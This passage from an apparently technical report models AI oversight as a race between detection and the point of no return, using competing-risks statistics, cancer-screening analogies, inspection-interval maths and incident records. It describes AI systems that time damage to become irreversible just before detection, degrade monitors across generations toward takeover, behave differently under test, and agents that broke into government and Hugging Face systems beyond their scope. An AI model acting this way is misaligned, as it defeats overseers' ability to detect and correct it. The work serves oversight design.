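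Wide bounds can still settle a decision. The purchasing company's right is worth about $45,000 a year if the times are independent, and between $10,000 and about $65,500 whatever the dependence. The lower bound assumes the lowest possible W and the most harm that could build up before correction. The company should keep the right in every case, but it would need to know more about the dependence to justify spending $30,000 a year to maintain it.

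The bounds can be wrong if the modeller uses the wrong distribution for N. Suppose the 30-day mean comes from accidental faults, but the company now faces a system that always makes the damage irreversible just before detection, if it is not irreversible already. W is then 0, even though the lower bound was 0.385. Such a system would also reduce the mean time to the point of no return to 7.5 days, so bounds based on its own behaviour would have included 0.

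### Why records cannot reveal the dependence

As with the cancer patients mentioned earlier, records of which event came first, and when, cannot show whether the times of detection and irreversibility are independent. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that for any model with dependent times, there is a model with independent times that produces exactly the same records.

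The proof builds the independent model from each event's hazard at every moment among the cases where nothing has happened yet. It gives the events independent times with these hazards. The new model reproduces the records because, at every moment, each event is as likely to happen next as it was in the original model.

An example shows why this matters for oversight. In the base case, races last 7.5 days on average and overseers win 75 percent of them. A "narrow-escape" case has the same detection times and the same lost races, but every problem overseers detect in time would have become irreversible one day after detection. Overseers correct these problems at once, so they never observe when the problems would have become irreversible. The two cases therefore produce identical records, but the mean time to the point of no return is 30 days in the base case and 8.25 days in the narrow-escape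 case.

Suppose the organisation then adds an approval step that delays every correction by two days. W falls from 0.75 to 0.70 in the base case and to 0 in the narrow-escape case. So if its records are a fair sample, an organisation can use them to estimate its current W without knowing anything about the dependence, but not to predict how W would change with a slower process, a smaller monitoring team or a faster detector.

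Learning later when each lost race became irreversible would not help distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in what would have happened after a successful correction. This information can sometimes reveal dependence, though. If the times are independent, the share of problems that became irreversible by day 10 should be the same among those detected in the third week as among those detected in the third month. A clear difference would rule out independence, but the narrow-escape case would pass this test despite its strong dependence.

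Tsiatis warned researchers not to treat a good fit as evidence of independence, because an independent model can always be made to fit. Estimates that assume independence can be badly wrong. In one of the paper's examples, with two dependent causes of death, 37 percent of animals would survive past age 10 (in arbitrary units) if only the first cause existed. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14 percent, even with perfect records of when each animal died and why.

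### What can still be estimated

We can still estimate the time and type of the first event, and each event's hazard among the races still in progress. The records also place loose limits on N. By day 10 of the base case, 26.4 percent of races are still in progress, so at least that share of problems takes longer than 10 days to become irreversible. Overseers have corrected another 55.2 percent, any of which might have stayed reversible past day 10. The true share is therefore between 26.4 and 81.6 percent, while independence would imply 71.7 percent. Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* attributes such bounds to Peterson and develops tighter versions.

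Getting a single answer requires an added assumption. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* describes one alternative to independence, called random signs censoring. It assumes that a machine gives some signal before it fails, and that the crew's chance of noticing the signal does not depend on the machine's age. The failures that the crew misses are then a representative sample of all the failures that would have happened without maintenance. For AI oversight, this would mean estimating N directly from the cases where a problem became irreversible before anyone detected it.

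That assumption, applied to the base case's records, gives a mean time to the point of no return of 7.5 days instead of 30. It would also mean every successful correction came only just in time. The modeller cannot tell from the records which estimate is right, and so needs to know how the warning signs arise. The 7.5-day estimate is more sensible if a fault becomes visible only when it is about to do lasting damage, and the 30-day estimate is more sensible if overseers find faults through routine reviews unrelated to the damage.

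The same review mentions two other approaches. One, the repair alert model, extends random signs censoring by describing how the crew's alertness changes over time. The other recovers the two separate distributions from the records, but the modeller must know the copula, the function that links them to their joint distribution. Overseers of AI systems will rarely know the copula, but they can try several plausible ones and see how much their conclusions change.

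More detailed records can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) establishes conditions under which information about each case overcomes the problem that Tsiatis identified. For overseers, the most useful information would be about factors that affect either the time of detection or the point of no return more than the other. Longer backup retention should delay the point of no return without changing detection, while an extra reviewer should speed up detection without changing the point of no return. Recording each system's capability would also help. In the earlier example, it would show that the overall W of 0.607 combines 0.964 for some systems with 0.25 for others.

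Experiments can do better still, because overseers can let a test problem continue after detecting it. They could plant a fault in an isolated copy of a system, record when the monitoring team recognises it, and keep the copy running to see when the damage would have become irreversible. Each run gives both times for the same problem, which ordinary records never do when correction succeeds. In the narrow-escape case, a few runs would reveal the one-day margin.

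Such tests best reveal dependence that comes from growing damage or from a shared trait such as capability. They are weaker evidence about deliberate timing, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently in deployment. Planted faults may also be easier to detect than real ones.

### When the systems change the oversight

Dependence can also build up across many problems. If AI systems help build the next generation of AI and the tools that monitor it, an undetected problem can make later ones harder to detect. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a model of this process in 2026, with Johnston as its main author.

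The model divides the AI labour used to develop new AI into two pools. Work is uncooperative if mature audits would flag it in hindsight as misbehaviour and it tends to produce similar behaviour in later systems. All other work is cooperative. By default, the two pools reproduce themselves equally well. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident. The model sets this leakage at 6.2 percent and includes no leakage in the other direction.

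Overseers fight back with what the model calls detect-and-fix coverage, the share of misbehaviour that their monitors, audits and corrections deal with. This share is

O = m/(m + e),

where m is the accumulated stock of detection and repair methods and e is the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape them. Humans and cooperative AI add to m. Uncooperative AI adds to e, and so does automation itself, because larger and faster systems are harder to follow. Coverage starts at 50 percent. Fixing a known problem takes time, so at first only 28 percent of misbehaviour is both covered and fixed.

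The uncooperative pool starts at 5 percent of AI labour, when humans do five times as much of the work as AI. Without fixes, about 7 of every 100 units of new work would be uncooperative, mostly through human leakage. Existing fixes intercept 28 percent of those units and leave about 5, so the share stays level. Once AI does nearly all the work, leakage contributes about 6 units and the uncooperative pool's own reproduction another 5. The same fixes now leave about 8 units, so the share starts to rise. As it rises, uncooperative work adds to e, coverage falls and the fixes intercept less.

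On the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, and the share passes that level roughly 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour. With a 25 percent uncooperative share, the model's equations give coverage of about 34 percent, down from 50 percent.

The model has no point of no return, but a fall in coverage would lower W. If coverage is the share of problems that overseers ever detect, and everything else is as in the base case, a fall from 50 to 34 percent would lower W from 0.375 to about 0.25. Overseers who used today's detection times to calculate the value of their correction right would then overestimate its later value.

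The result is very sensitive to the inputs.

| Change from the central estimates | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage | Under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads to later systems | About 1.5% |
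| Uncooperative work reproduces 3–4% more effectively | Full takeover |

Even an extremely high fixing rate leaves the share at about 8 percent, because overseers cannot fix problems they have not detected. EleutherAI sampled many combinations of inputs, with initial coverage from 30 to 90 percent and leakage mostly from 0.6 to 22 percent, and the share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of cases. When leakage and reproduction fluctuated over time, the proportion of such cases fell to between 20 and 29 percent, because temporary surges of uncooperative work do more harm than lulls do good.

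The 25 percent figure deserves little weight as a forecast. The model treats all misbehaviour as if it spread to later systems, although almost none does today. The estimate of initial coverage relies on loosely related evidence, including the share of cyber intrusions that organisations detect themselves, which has stayed near 43 percent for a decade. Leakage and reproduction rates stay constant in the central model, society does not respond as misbehaviour rises, and overseers never correct a cooperative system by mistake. EleutherAI acknowledges all of these simplifications, and Johnston puts little weight on the outputs as predictions because they depend so heavily on the least certain inputs.

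One of the model's implications has some support. If detection methods improve while an old AI model stays the same, newer audits should find more misbehaviour in it. EleutherAI found this pattern in successive reports from the AI developer Anthropic. But the same pattern would appear if newer audits mistakenly flagged more harmless behaviour, so researchers would need to know the false-alarm rate before using these results to estimate coverage.

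There is more reason to expect some warning when failures are sudden. New uncooperative systems need time to weaken oversight, so a sudden influx of them raises observed misbehaviour even if overseers catch only a tenth of what occurs. Slow deterioration is harder to recognise because the share of misbehaviour that overseers catch can fall as misbehaviour grows. Of the futures EleutherAI sampled in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI labour equalled human labour, 60 percent ended well, compared with 29 percent of those in which it was higher. But every future that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, and observed misbehaviour in the two never differed by more than two percentage points.

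## Estimating the two times from incident records

An organisation needs a fair sample of its problems to estimate even its current win probability, W, and incident records rarely provide one. Some problems never enter the records, others enter late, and many entries lack a date needed for the calculation.

### Which dates to collect

Each case needs four dates: when the problem began, when the overseers recognised it, when a correction took effect, and when someone disclosed it publicly. The first three give the detection time D and the response lag R. The disclosure date is not part of the model, but outside researchers cannot count a case until it is disclosed. If anyone knows when the damage became irreversible, the record should include that date too.

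One incident can have several detection times if several organisations have to recognise it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case of the Australian statistics portal from documents tabled in parliament. The portal belonged to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurer Medicare.

| Event | Australian date, 2026 | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
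| An OpenAI agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister discloses the incident | 24 September | 97 |

Bouke dates the break-in and its detection each a day earlier than the table does, probably because of the time difference. D is 54 days for OpenAI, which could restrain its agents, and 88 days for Services Australia, which could repair the portal.

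The 54-day detection time is a poor measure of how hard the break-in was to notice, because it was determined by the date of a review. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the break-in during an extensive review of past training and evaluation runs. If the agent had broken in a month earlier, the same review would have produced a D of about 85 days.

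Even the onset was disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's code had directed visitors to a page that needed no login, so the agent might not have needed to hack anything. But OpenAI told the agency by email that a model had made the server carry out instructions and had created a test file on it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

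Nobody has given a date for the point of no return, N. If the loss is an outsider reading non-public files, the damage became irreversible almost immediately. If the loss is the exposure of patients' records, N is censored, because neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the exposure happened.

### Estimating cumulative incidence

With a list of such cases, a modeller can use the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which extends the ordinary survival curve to competing events. It estimates the probability that correction has come first by time t as

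F(t) = Σ S(tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ, summed over the correction times tᵢ up to t.

Here nᵢ is the number of cases still under observation just before tᵢ, with neither event yet recorded, dᵢ is the number corrected at tᵢ, and S(tᵢ) is the estimated probability that neither event had happened before tᵢ. The same sum over the times of irreversibility gives the probability that irreversibility came first. Censored cases count towards nᵢ until they leave the record.

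Suppose a company starts recording faults on 1 April, and a full audit on 30 June uncovers every fault its ordinary oversight has missed. The record then contains ten faults. Three were still undetected and reversible when the audit found them, so they are censored. The last three columns give the running estimates.

| Onset | Days in the race | How it ended | Faults still in the race | Corrected in time | Irreversible first | Neither |
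|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 2 | Corrected | 10 | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 10 May | 3 | Irreversible | 9 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| 12 April | 5 | Corrected | 8 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| 24 June | 6 | Censored | 7 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 June | 8 | Corrected | 6 | 31.7% | 10.0% | 58.3% |
| 20 April | 12 | Irreversible | 5 | 31.7% | 21.7% | 46.7% |
| 6 May | 15 | Corrected | 4 | 43.3% | 21.7% | 35.0% |
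| 12 June | 18 | Censored | 3 | 43.3% | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| 1 May | 25 | Corrected | 2 | 60.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| 21 May | 40 | Censored | 1 | 60.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |

Just before day 8, the estimated chance that neither event has happened is 70 percent. Overseers then correct one of the six remaining faults, so the estimated share corrected rises by a sixth of 70 percent, or 11.7 points. Each of the first three events added only 10 points. The day 8 increase is larger because the estimator spreads the censored fault's share of the probability evenly over the six faults that remained.

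The record leaves 17.5 percent unresolved, so the estimate of W lies between 0.608 and 0.783. One common shortcut, dropping the three censored faults, leaves five corrections out of seven, or 71 percent. Another, treating the irreversible faults as censored in an ordinary survival curve, gives 75 percent corrected by day 25 instead of 60.8 percent.

Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.608 is wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Bouke's software calculates such intervals by resampling the recorded runs many times. It keeps runs of the same task together because they are not independent. Faults with a common cause also need to be resampled together.

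The estimator also requires that the reason for censoring be unrelated to what would have happened to the fault next. An audit on a date fixed in advance satisfies this. If the company switched off agents whenever they began to look suspicious, the censored faults would differ from the rest and the estimate would be biased.

### When lost races never enter the record

Few organisations have an audit that finds every problem. A fault may destroy the logs that would have revealed it, or a company may write up only the problems it fixed. Statisticians call these missing cases truncated. Unlike censored cases, they do not appear in the records at all, and nobody knows how many there are.

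Truncation makes detection look fast. Suppose lost races never enter the record. A problem detected on day t then appears only if it was still reversible on day t, so in the base case the recorded times follow a density proportional to

λe^(−λt) × e^(−μt) = λe^(−(λ + μ)t).

This is the shape of an exponential distribution with hazard λ + μ, so the recorded times average 1/(λ + μ) days instead of 1/λ. The table shows the results of using the recorded mean as an estimate of the true mean time to the point of no return, when that true mean is 30 days.

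| True mean detection time | Mean in the record | True W | W calculated from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7.5 days | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 100 days | 23 days | 0.231 | 0.565 |
| 1,000 days | 29 days | 0.029 | 0.507 |

The recorded mean stays below 30 days and the calculated W stays above 0.5, however slow detection is. The error, which is small for good overseers, becomes very large for bad ones, so a comparison between organisations hides most of the difference between them.

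In principle, the analyst can correct the bias by subtracting the hazard of irreversibility from the reciprocal of the recorded mean. If the recorded mean is 23.1 days and the hazard of irreversibility is 1/30 per day, the difference is about 0.01 per day, which gives a mean detection time of about 100 days. But a 10 percent error in the recorded mean would change that estimate to 68 or 165 days, depending on the direction of the error, and the analyst rarely knows the hazard of irreversibility. It is usually better to look for the missing cases through customer complaints, insurance claims or comparisons with old backups.

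### Length bias and lead time in cancer screening

An audit on a single day creates the opposite bias, because it is more likely to find problems that stay hidden for a long time. Cancer researchers have studied this bias since the 1960s. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* (Baker, 2024) defines the sojourn time as how long a cancer would remain detectable by screening before it caused symptoms, if nobody screened for it. The lead time is the part of that period that remains when a screening test finds the cancer.

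A cancer with a sojourn time of ten years is ten times as likely to be present on the day of a screening test as one with a sojourn time of one year. Because of this length-biased sampling, the cancers found at a single screening have an average sojourn time of E[T²]/E[T], where T is the sojourn time across all cancers. If T is exponentially distributed, this is twice the ordinary mean. If the time AI faults stay hidden without an audit is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of 10 days, the faults that a one-day audit finds would otherwise have stayed hidden for 20 days on average, with about 10 days before the audit and a lead time of about 10 days after it.

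Draisma and Rosmalen (2013), in *A note on the catch-up time method*, work through a prostate cancer example. In one of their models, the mean sojourn time is 6.80 years for all cancers but 16.43 years for those present at the screening, of which 9.63 years are lead time.

Nobody observes sojourn times directly, because doctors treat the cancers they find. Researchers have to infer them from how many cancers screening detects and how many appear without it. For breast cancer, Draisma and Rosmalen estimated a mean of 1.93 years with one model and 1.98 with another, using data from a New York trial. For prostate cancer, three calculations on the same data gave 6.80, 8.16 and 11.64 years. Each 95 percent confidence interval spanned less than two years, so the choice of model mattered more than chance. The estimates differ because prostate cancer diagnoses were rising and the models make different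 assumptions about whether sojourn time is independent of when a cancer begins or of when doctors would diagnose it. With a constant rate of diagnosis, the estimates would have been equal. An organisation that is rapidly adding AI agents will probably face the same difficulty.

The simplest of these methods carries over well. In a steady state, the number of hidden cases equals the rate at which cases are discovered multiplied by the average time they stay hidden. Suppose two faults a week are discovered through complaints, and an audit finds ten that were still hidden. If the audit found every hidden fault, faults stay hidden for five weeks on average. If it found only half, 20 were hidden and the average is ten weeks.

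The audit's sensitivity therefore matters as much as the count. *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening* (Geurts, Aarts and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 estimation methods and found this trade-off between sojourn time and sensitivity in data from a French bowel cancer programme. One method estimated a sojourn time of 2 years and a test sensitivity of 75 percent, while others estimated about 5 years and 50 percent. AI overseers can measure an audit's sensitivity by planting known faults beforehand and counting how many it finds, which cancer researchers cannot do.

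Sojourn time ends when symptoms appear, however, and a cancer may become incurable before or after that, so sojourn time can't substitute for N. The equivalent for an AI system is the time until a problem becomes apparent without monitoring, which measures how much earlier a monitor could find the problem than someone would complain about it.

Lead time can also make a useless correction look effective. Suppose a fault becomes irreversible on day 30 and no available fix works. If overseers recognise it on day 25, the loss comes 5 days later. If a new monitor lets them recognise it on day 10, the loss comes 20 days later. Survival time measured from recognition is four times as long, but the loss still happens on day 30. Both times are therefore measured from the fault's onset.

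Another complication is overdiagnosis, which Baker defines as detecting a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. Some AI faults would similarly never have done lasting harm, so overseers who fix them record a win without preventing a loss. If a company wins 75 of 100 races but 30 of those wins were against such faults, its W for the dangerous ones is 45 out of 70, or 0.643.

### Bouke's audit of the public record

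Bouke checked whether published reports on AI agents contain enough information for a competing-risks analysis. Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings, publications by developers and safety institutes, and two public incident databases for material dated from 1 January 2025 to 26 September 2026, then followed citations in both directions. The search stopped after two consecutive rounds found nothing new. An incident qualified only if it had a primary source, such as the developer's own report.

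Of the 22 incidents that qualified, 12 happened during evaluations, 6 in internal tests, 3 in training or evaluation environments that reached public services, and 1 in deployment. The sample therefore provides almost no information about how quickly businesses detect problems in the agents they use. In 20 incidents, the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope. In 13, according to the report, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. In nine, it is unclear from the report whether the agent could have completed the task within its permitted scope. Most of the evaluation incidents have no detection date, so nobody outside the developer can calculate D for them.

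The 102 evaluations should be more informative, because researchers control what they record. Bouke's counts show what they left out.

| Information the analysis needs | Evaluations that provide it, at least in part |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or broken specifications | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these outcomes | 20 |
| Failed runs kept apart from runs that exhausted their budget | 20 |
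| Blocked attempts kept apart from successful ones | 23 |
| Step-by-step records of each run | 26 |
| Every field needed for the full analysis | 0 |

In 79 evaluations, the researchers counted runs that exhausted their budget as failures, although these runs should have been treated as censored. The evaluation that came closest to meeting all the requirements compared levels of reasoning effort in 840 runs but did not record safe stopping as an outcome.

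Incomplete records can still answer narrower questions. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes an evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents discussed some of the tasks on their improvised message board, and 93 percent of those came from the unsolved set. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one:

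(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

This indicates where problems are likely to begin, but it includes no times, so it is not a ratio of hazards.

A second reader, who had not seen the first reader's answers, agreed with them on whether several agents had coordinated in 86 percent of incidents, on safe stopping in 77 percent, and on whether the task was feasible in only 55 percent. A third pass settled the answers for 50 evaluations, including every one with step-by-step records, but the answers for the other 52 come from a single reading. Bouke developed both the model and the questions designed around it, and did not claim an exhaustive search. The main finding still holds because even the most generous reading of every unclear answer leaves no evaluation with all the required fields. The count of 22 incidents is less useful, since it depends on what developers chose to publish and cannot be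 turned into a rate.

### Delays in published cases

Bouke lists the month of both the event and its disclosure for 19 of the 22 incidents. The median gap is three months, and the longest is 11. But the search ended in September 2026, so an incident from July could appear in the audit only if someone disclosed it within about two months. The audit therefore misses slow disclosures of recent incidents, which makes the typical delay look too short.

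Statisticians correct for this by working backwards from the longest delay and, at each step, counting only incidents old enough for a delay of that length to be visible. Four of the incidents began at least 11 months before the search ended, and one of them took 11 months to disclose, so an estimated three quarters of delays are shorter. The same calculation gives factors of 3/4 at eight months, 5/6 at five months and 3/4 at four months. Multiplying them gives

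3/4 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 3/4 ≈ 0.35.

So about 35 percent of delays last three months or less, compared with 68 percent in the uncorrected list, and the median rises from three months to five. The estimate is rough because the first two factors are each based on only four incidents. It covers only delays of up to 11 months and assumes that developers' habits did not change, although they disclosed eight of the 22 incidents in September 2026. OpenAI told Martin that its review of past misbehaviour would take months, so more old incidents may still appear.

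Rapid growth in the number of problems creates the same bias in detection times. If new problems double every 90 days, recent ones dominate the record, and those detected so far are mostly the ones that were quick to detect. A true mean detection time of 100 days would appear to be about 56 days, even if overseers eventually detected every problem and none became irreversible.

Published delays also measure different things, as the next table shows. The second row comes from the alert and the revoked credentials described earlier, the dates in the next two rows come from Bouke's list of sources, and the last row comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*.

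| Case | Period | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian portal | Break-in on 18 June 2026 to detection on 11 August | 54 days | D, for the developer |
| Hugging Face intrusion | First alert on 27 June 2026 to first revoked credentials on 19 July | 22 days | Response lag, counted from the alert |
| OpenAI agents' unsanctioned writes to a package repository | First incident on 8 May 2026 to OpenAI's report on 16 September | 131 days | An upper limit on D |
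| Claude Opus 4.6 test version that tried to abort its task | January 2026 to Anthropic's report on 9 September | 7 to 8 months | An upper limit on D |
| Intruders in computer networks | Intrusion to detection | Median of 14 days | D, for intrusions that someone discovered |

Averaging these figures would mix detection times, response lags and publication schedules. The two upper limits can still serve as censored observations, because the developer must have recognised each problem before reporting it. Mandiant's median comes from far more cases than the other figures, but most of the intruders in those cases were people. The median is a reasonable starting point for an AI agent that breaks into a network, but a poor one for an agent that quietly corrupts records.

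### When nobody has observed a point of no return

Bouke's audit did not cover when the damage from each incident became irreversible. If a problem is successfully corrected, no one can observe when it would have become irreversible. A modeller may therefore have many cases but no observed value of N.

A record with no losses still limits how common losses can be. If each of n independent cases has a probability p of passing the point of no return before correction, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a p of about 3/n, the largest value reasonably consistent with a record of no losses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 100 comparable cases was lost, the probability of a loss could still be as high as about 3 percent.

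The cases must be independent of one another and comparable to future problems, and the record must be complete. If the 100 cases came from only ten underlying faults, with ten near-identical copies of each, the effective sample size would be 10 and the upper limit on the risk about 26 percent. If a fifth of future problems were of a kind the record does not include, the overall risk could be as high as 22 percent, since the record places no limit on the risk from the new kind. If problems that become irreversible before they are detected never enter the record, it will show none, however high the risk. In the base case, an analyst with 100 entries from such a record would put the risk at no more than 3 percent when it is actually 25 percent.

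The rule also applies to hazards, with the total time at risk in place of the number of cases. Suppose overseers corrected 100 problems after exactly one day each, with no losses. Over those 100 problem-days, the hazard of irreversibility could be as high as 0.03 per day, which corresponds to a mean N of 33 days. If the organisation then relaxed its monitoring and took 10 days on average to detect problems, this limit would imply a W of at least 0.77. But that assumes a constant hazard, and one-day cases provide no evidence about the hazard on later days, however many cases there are. If problems actually became irreversible when a backup expired on day 7, all 100 early corrections would still have succeeded, but W under the relaxed monitoring would be only 0.50.

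Experts can fill part of this gap. They usually know the mechanisms better than the overall time, so it helps to ask about each mechanism separately, for example when backups expire, when customers start to rely on wrong data, or when staff can no longer do the work by hand. Drills can check some of the answers. When experts disagree, the modeller should average the win probabilities rather than the times. Suppose three experts put the median N at 5, 30 and 120 days. With exponential times and a mean detection time of 10 days, these imply a W of 0.42, 0.81 and 0.95, which average 0.73. Averaging the three medians first would give 0.88, because the most optimistic expert's estimate would dominate the average.

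The modeller can often avoid estimating N precisely by calculating how short it would have to be to change the decision. In the purchasing example, the correction right pays for itself if the mean N is longer than about 3 days when detection takes 10 days on average, or longer than about 34 days when detection takes 100. If experts put the mean N somewhere between 5 and 30 days, the right pays for itself in the first case but not in the second. The company would then learn more from measuring its own detection time, including the cases missing from its record, than from narrowing down N.

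## Choosing inspection intervals and alarm thresholds

Once an organisation has estimated how soon its problems become irreversible, it can decide how often to look for them and how much evidence to require before acting. Frequent checks and sensitive alarms both shorten the detection time D, but checks cost money and sensitive alarms are more often false.

### The delay-time model

Maintenance engineers have long had to choose inspection intervals. Christer proposed a model for the upkeep of buildings in 1976, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to factories. In this model, a defect that an inspection could reveal, such as unusual heat or vibration, appears before a machine breaks down. The machine keeps working for a period called the delay time, then fails. An inspection during the delay time can prevent the failure.

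The delay time depends partly on who is looking. Wang, in *Delay Time Modelling*, gives the example of a car exhaust that falls off because its bracket has corroded. The driver gets almost no warning, but a mechanic looking under the car could have seen the corrosion weeks or months earlier.

In the race between detection and irreversibility, the delay time is N, the time from onset to the point of no return, provided that onset means the first moment a check could find the problem. If a fault leaves no trace for its first ten days and becomes irreversible on day 30, checks have only 20 days to find it.

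Suppose overseers check every T days, every check finds any problem that is present, and correction is immediate. A problem is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so the wait x until the next check is uniformly distributed between 0 and T. The overseers lose if N is shorter than that wait, which has probability F(x), where F is the cumulative distribution of N. Averaging over all possible waits gives the probability that the problem becomes irreversible before the next check:

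B(T) = (1/T) × ∫ F(x) dx, from x = 0 to T.

Wang's formula for the expected number of failures between two inspections is the same integral multiplied by the rate at which defects appear. If N is exponential with hazard μ, the integral gives

B(T) = 1 − (1 − e^(−μT))/(μT).

If N is always exactly 30 days, B(T) is zero for intervals of up to 30 days and 1 − 30/T for longer ones.

| Days between checks | Loss probability, N exponential with mean 30 days | Loss probability, N exactly 30 days |
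|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.683 | 0.667 |

Monthly checks always catch the problem before it becomes irreversible if the time to irreversibility, N, is fixed, but they are too late more than a third of the time if N is exponentially distributed. With quarterly checks, the shape of N's distribution hardly affects how often problems are caught in time.

Checking every 20 days gives the same mean detection time as the base case and a win probability W of 0.730, close to the base case's 0.750. A response lag has a larger effect. If overseers need five days to act on what a weekly check finds, the loss probability rises from 0.108 to 0.245.

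### Checks that miss problems

Wang found that the case studies did not support the assumption of perfect inspection. Suppose each check finds a problem with probability r, independently of earlier checks. To win at the first check, the problem must still be reversible, which has probability 1 − B(T), and the check must find it. After each miss, the problem must stay reversible for another T days. Adding up the chances of winning at the first check, the second and so on gives

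W = r × (1 − B(T)) / (1 − (1 − r) × e^(−μT)).

If each weekly check catches half of the problems present, W is 0.5 × 0.892 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.792) = 0.738. The loss probability, 1 − W, rises from 0.108 with perfect weekly checks to 0.262, about the same as with perfect checks every 19 days. If every problem instead became irreversible after exactly 30 days, the loss probability would rise only from 0 to 0.054, because each problem would get at least four checks.

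These figures assume that each check has an independent chance of finding a problem. If the checks instead always find half of problems and never find the other half, the loss probability is 0.554, and checking more often cannot bring it below 0.5. Overseers can find out which case applies by planting faults and checking for each one several times.

### How often to check

The purchasing company from the earlier example has a 10 percent chance each year of a problem that costs $1 million, so without any checks it would lose $100,000 a year on average. Suppose each check costs $200. To keep the calculation simple, assume that timely fixes always work and that problems do no damage before correction. The yearly cost of checking every T days is then

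365 × $200/T + $100,000 × B(T).

| Days between checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss, exponential N | Total, exponential N | Total, N exactly 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $73,000 | $1,600 | $74,600 | $73,000 |
| 7 | $10,400 | $10,800 | $21,200 | $10,400 |
| 14 | $5,200 | $20,100 | $25,300 | $5,200 |
| 30 | $2,400 | $36,800 | $39,200 | $2,400 |
| 90 | $800 | $68,300 | $69,100 | $67,500 |

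With an exponential N, the best interval is about a week. Checking every five or ten days costs only about 5 or 6 percent more, so the company doesn't need to find the exact optimum. With a fixed 30-day deadline, the best interval is 30 days, and checking weekly would waste $8,000 a year. But if the company assumed a fixed deadline when N was actually exponential, and so checked every 30 days, it would pay $39,200 instead of $21,200.

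For intervals much shorter than the mean of N, B(T) is close to μT/2, and the best interval is approximately

T = √(2c/(λμL)),

where c is the cost of a check, λ is the daily chance that a problem begins and L is the loss. This gives 6.6 days for the company. Because of the square root, checks that cost four times as much should be only half as frequent.

Checks that miss half of problems should be more frequent. For the company, the best interval falls to just under five days, and the yearly cost rises to about $34,700.

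Damage that builds up before a defect is corrected can raise costs much more than it shortens the best inspection interval. In *Insight into cost of defective state using delay-time concept*, Santos and Cavalcante calculate the best interval for a component whose inspections cost $0.50, repairs $1 and failures $5. Adding a charge of $4 for each unit of time that a defect persists raises the cost per unit of time by 16 percent but shortens the best interval by less than 2 percent. In the purchasing example, counting the $5,000 of damage a day would shorten the best interval by about half a day.

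### Checks that condemn a healthy system

A check can also report a problem that does not exist. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019), in *Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure and an unrevealed defective state*, model a valve that must close off part of a pipeline in an emergency. An engineer tests the valve by shutting it and measuring how much still flows through, then replaces it if the flow exceeds a limit. Because of measurement error, a sound valve can fail this test and a broken one can pass. With a lower limit, the engineer replaces more sound valves but misses fewer broken ones.

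Cavalcante and colleagues conclude that inspection is worth its cost if these error probabilities are not too large, and that replacing the valve at a fixed age makes up for poor inspections. Routine resets of an AI system make up for poor inspections in the same way.

Suppose 2 percent of the purchasing company's checks wrongly lead to a shutdown, and each of these shutdowns costs $10,000. This raises the average cost of a check from $200 to $400, which lengthens the best interval from about 7 days to about 10.5.

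Cavalcante and colleagues also study policies that postpone action until a second positive result. The company could keep its weekly checks and shut the agent down only if two in a row found a problem. If errors in different checks were independent, this would save about $10,200 a year in mistaken shutdowns. But each real problem would have another week to become irreversible, adding about $18,600 to the expected loss. Repeating the check the next day instead would save nearly as much and add only $2,900 to the expected loss. The second check is useful only if its errors are independent, so it should be done by a different person or with a different method.

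Overseers can space their checks unevenly. Bayraktar and Kravitz (2012), in *Quickest Detection with Discretely Controlled Observations*, study an observer who can look only a limited number of times, like a sensor with a small battery, and who chooses when to look next based on what earlier looks revealed. They prove that as the number of looks grows, the best achievable result approaches that of continuous observation.

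### Detecting a change in noisy readings

Continuous monitoring poses a different problem, because a single reading rarely shows whether something is wrong. For example, a monitor might count an agent's unusual database queries every hour. The count varies even when the agent is working normally, and a fault raises it only on average. Quickest change detection is the study of when such readings justify an alarm.

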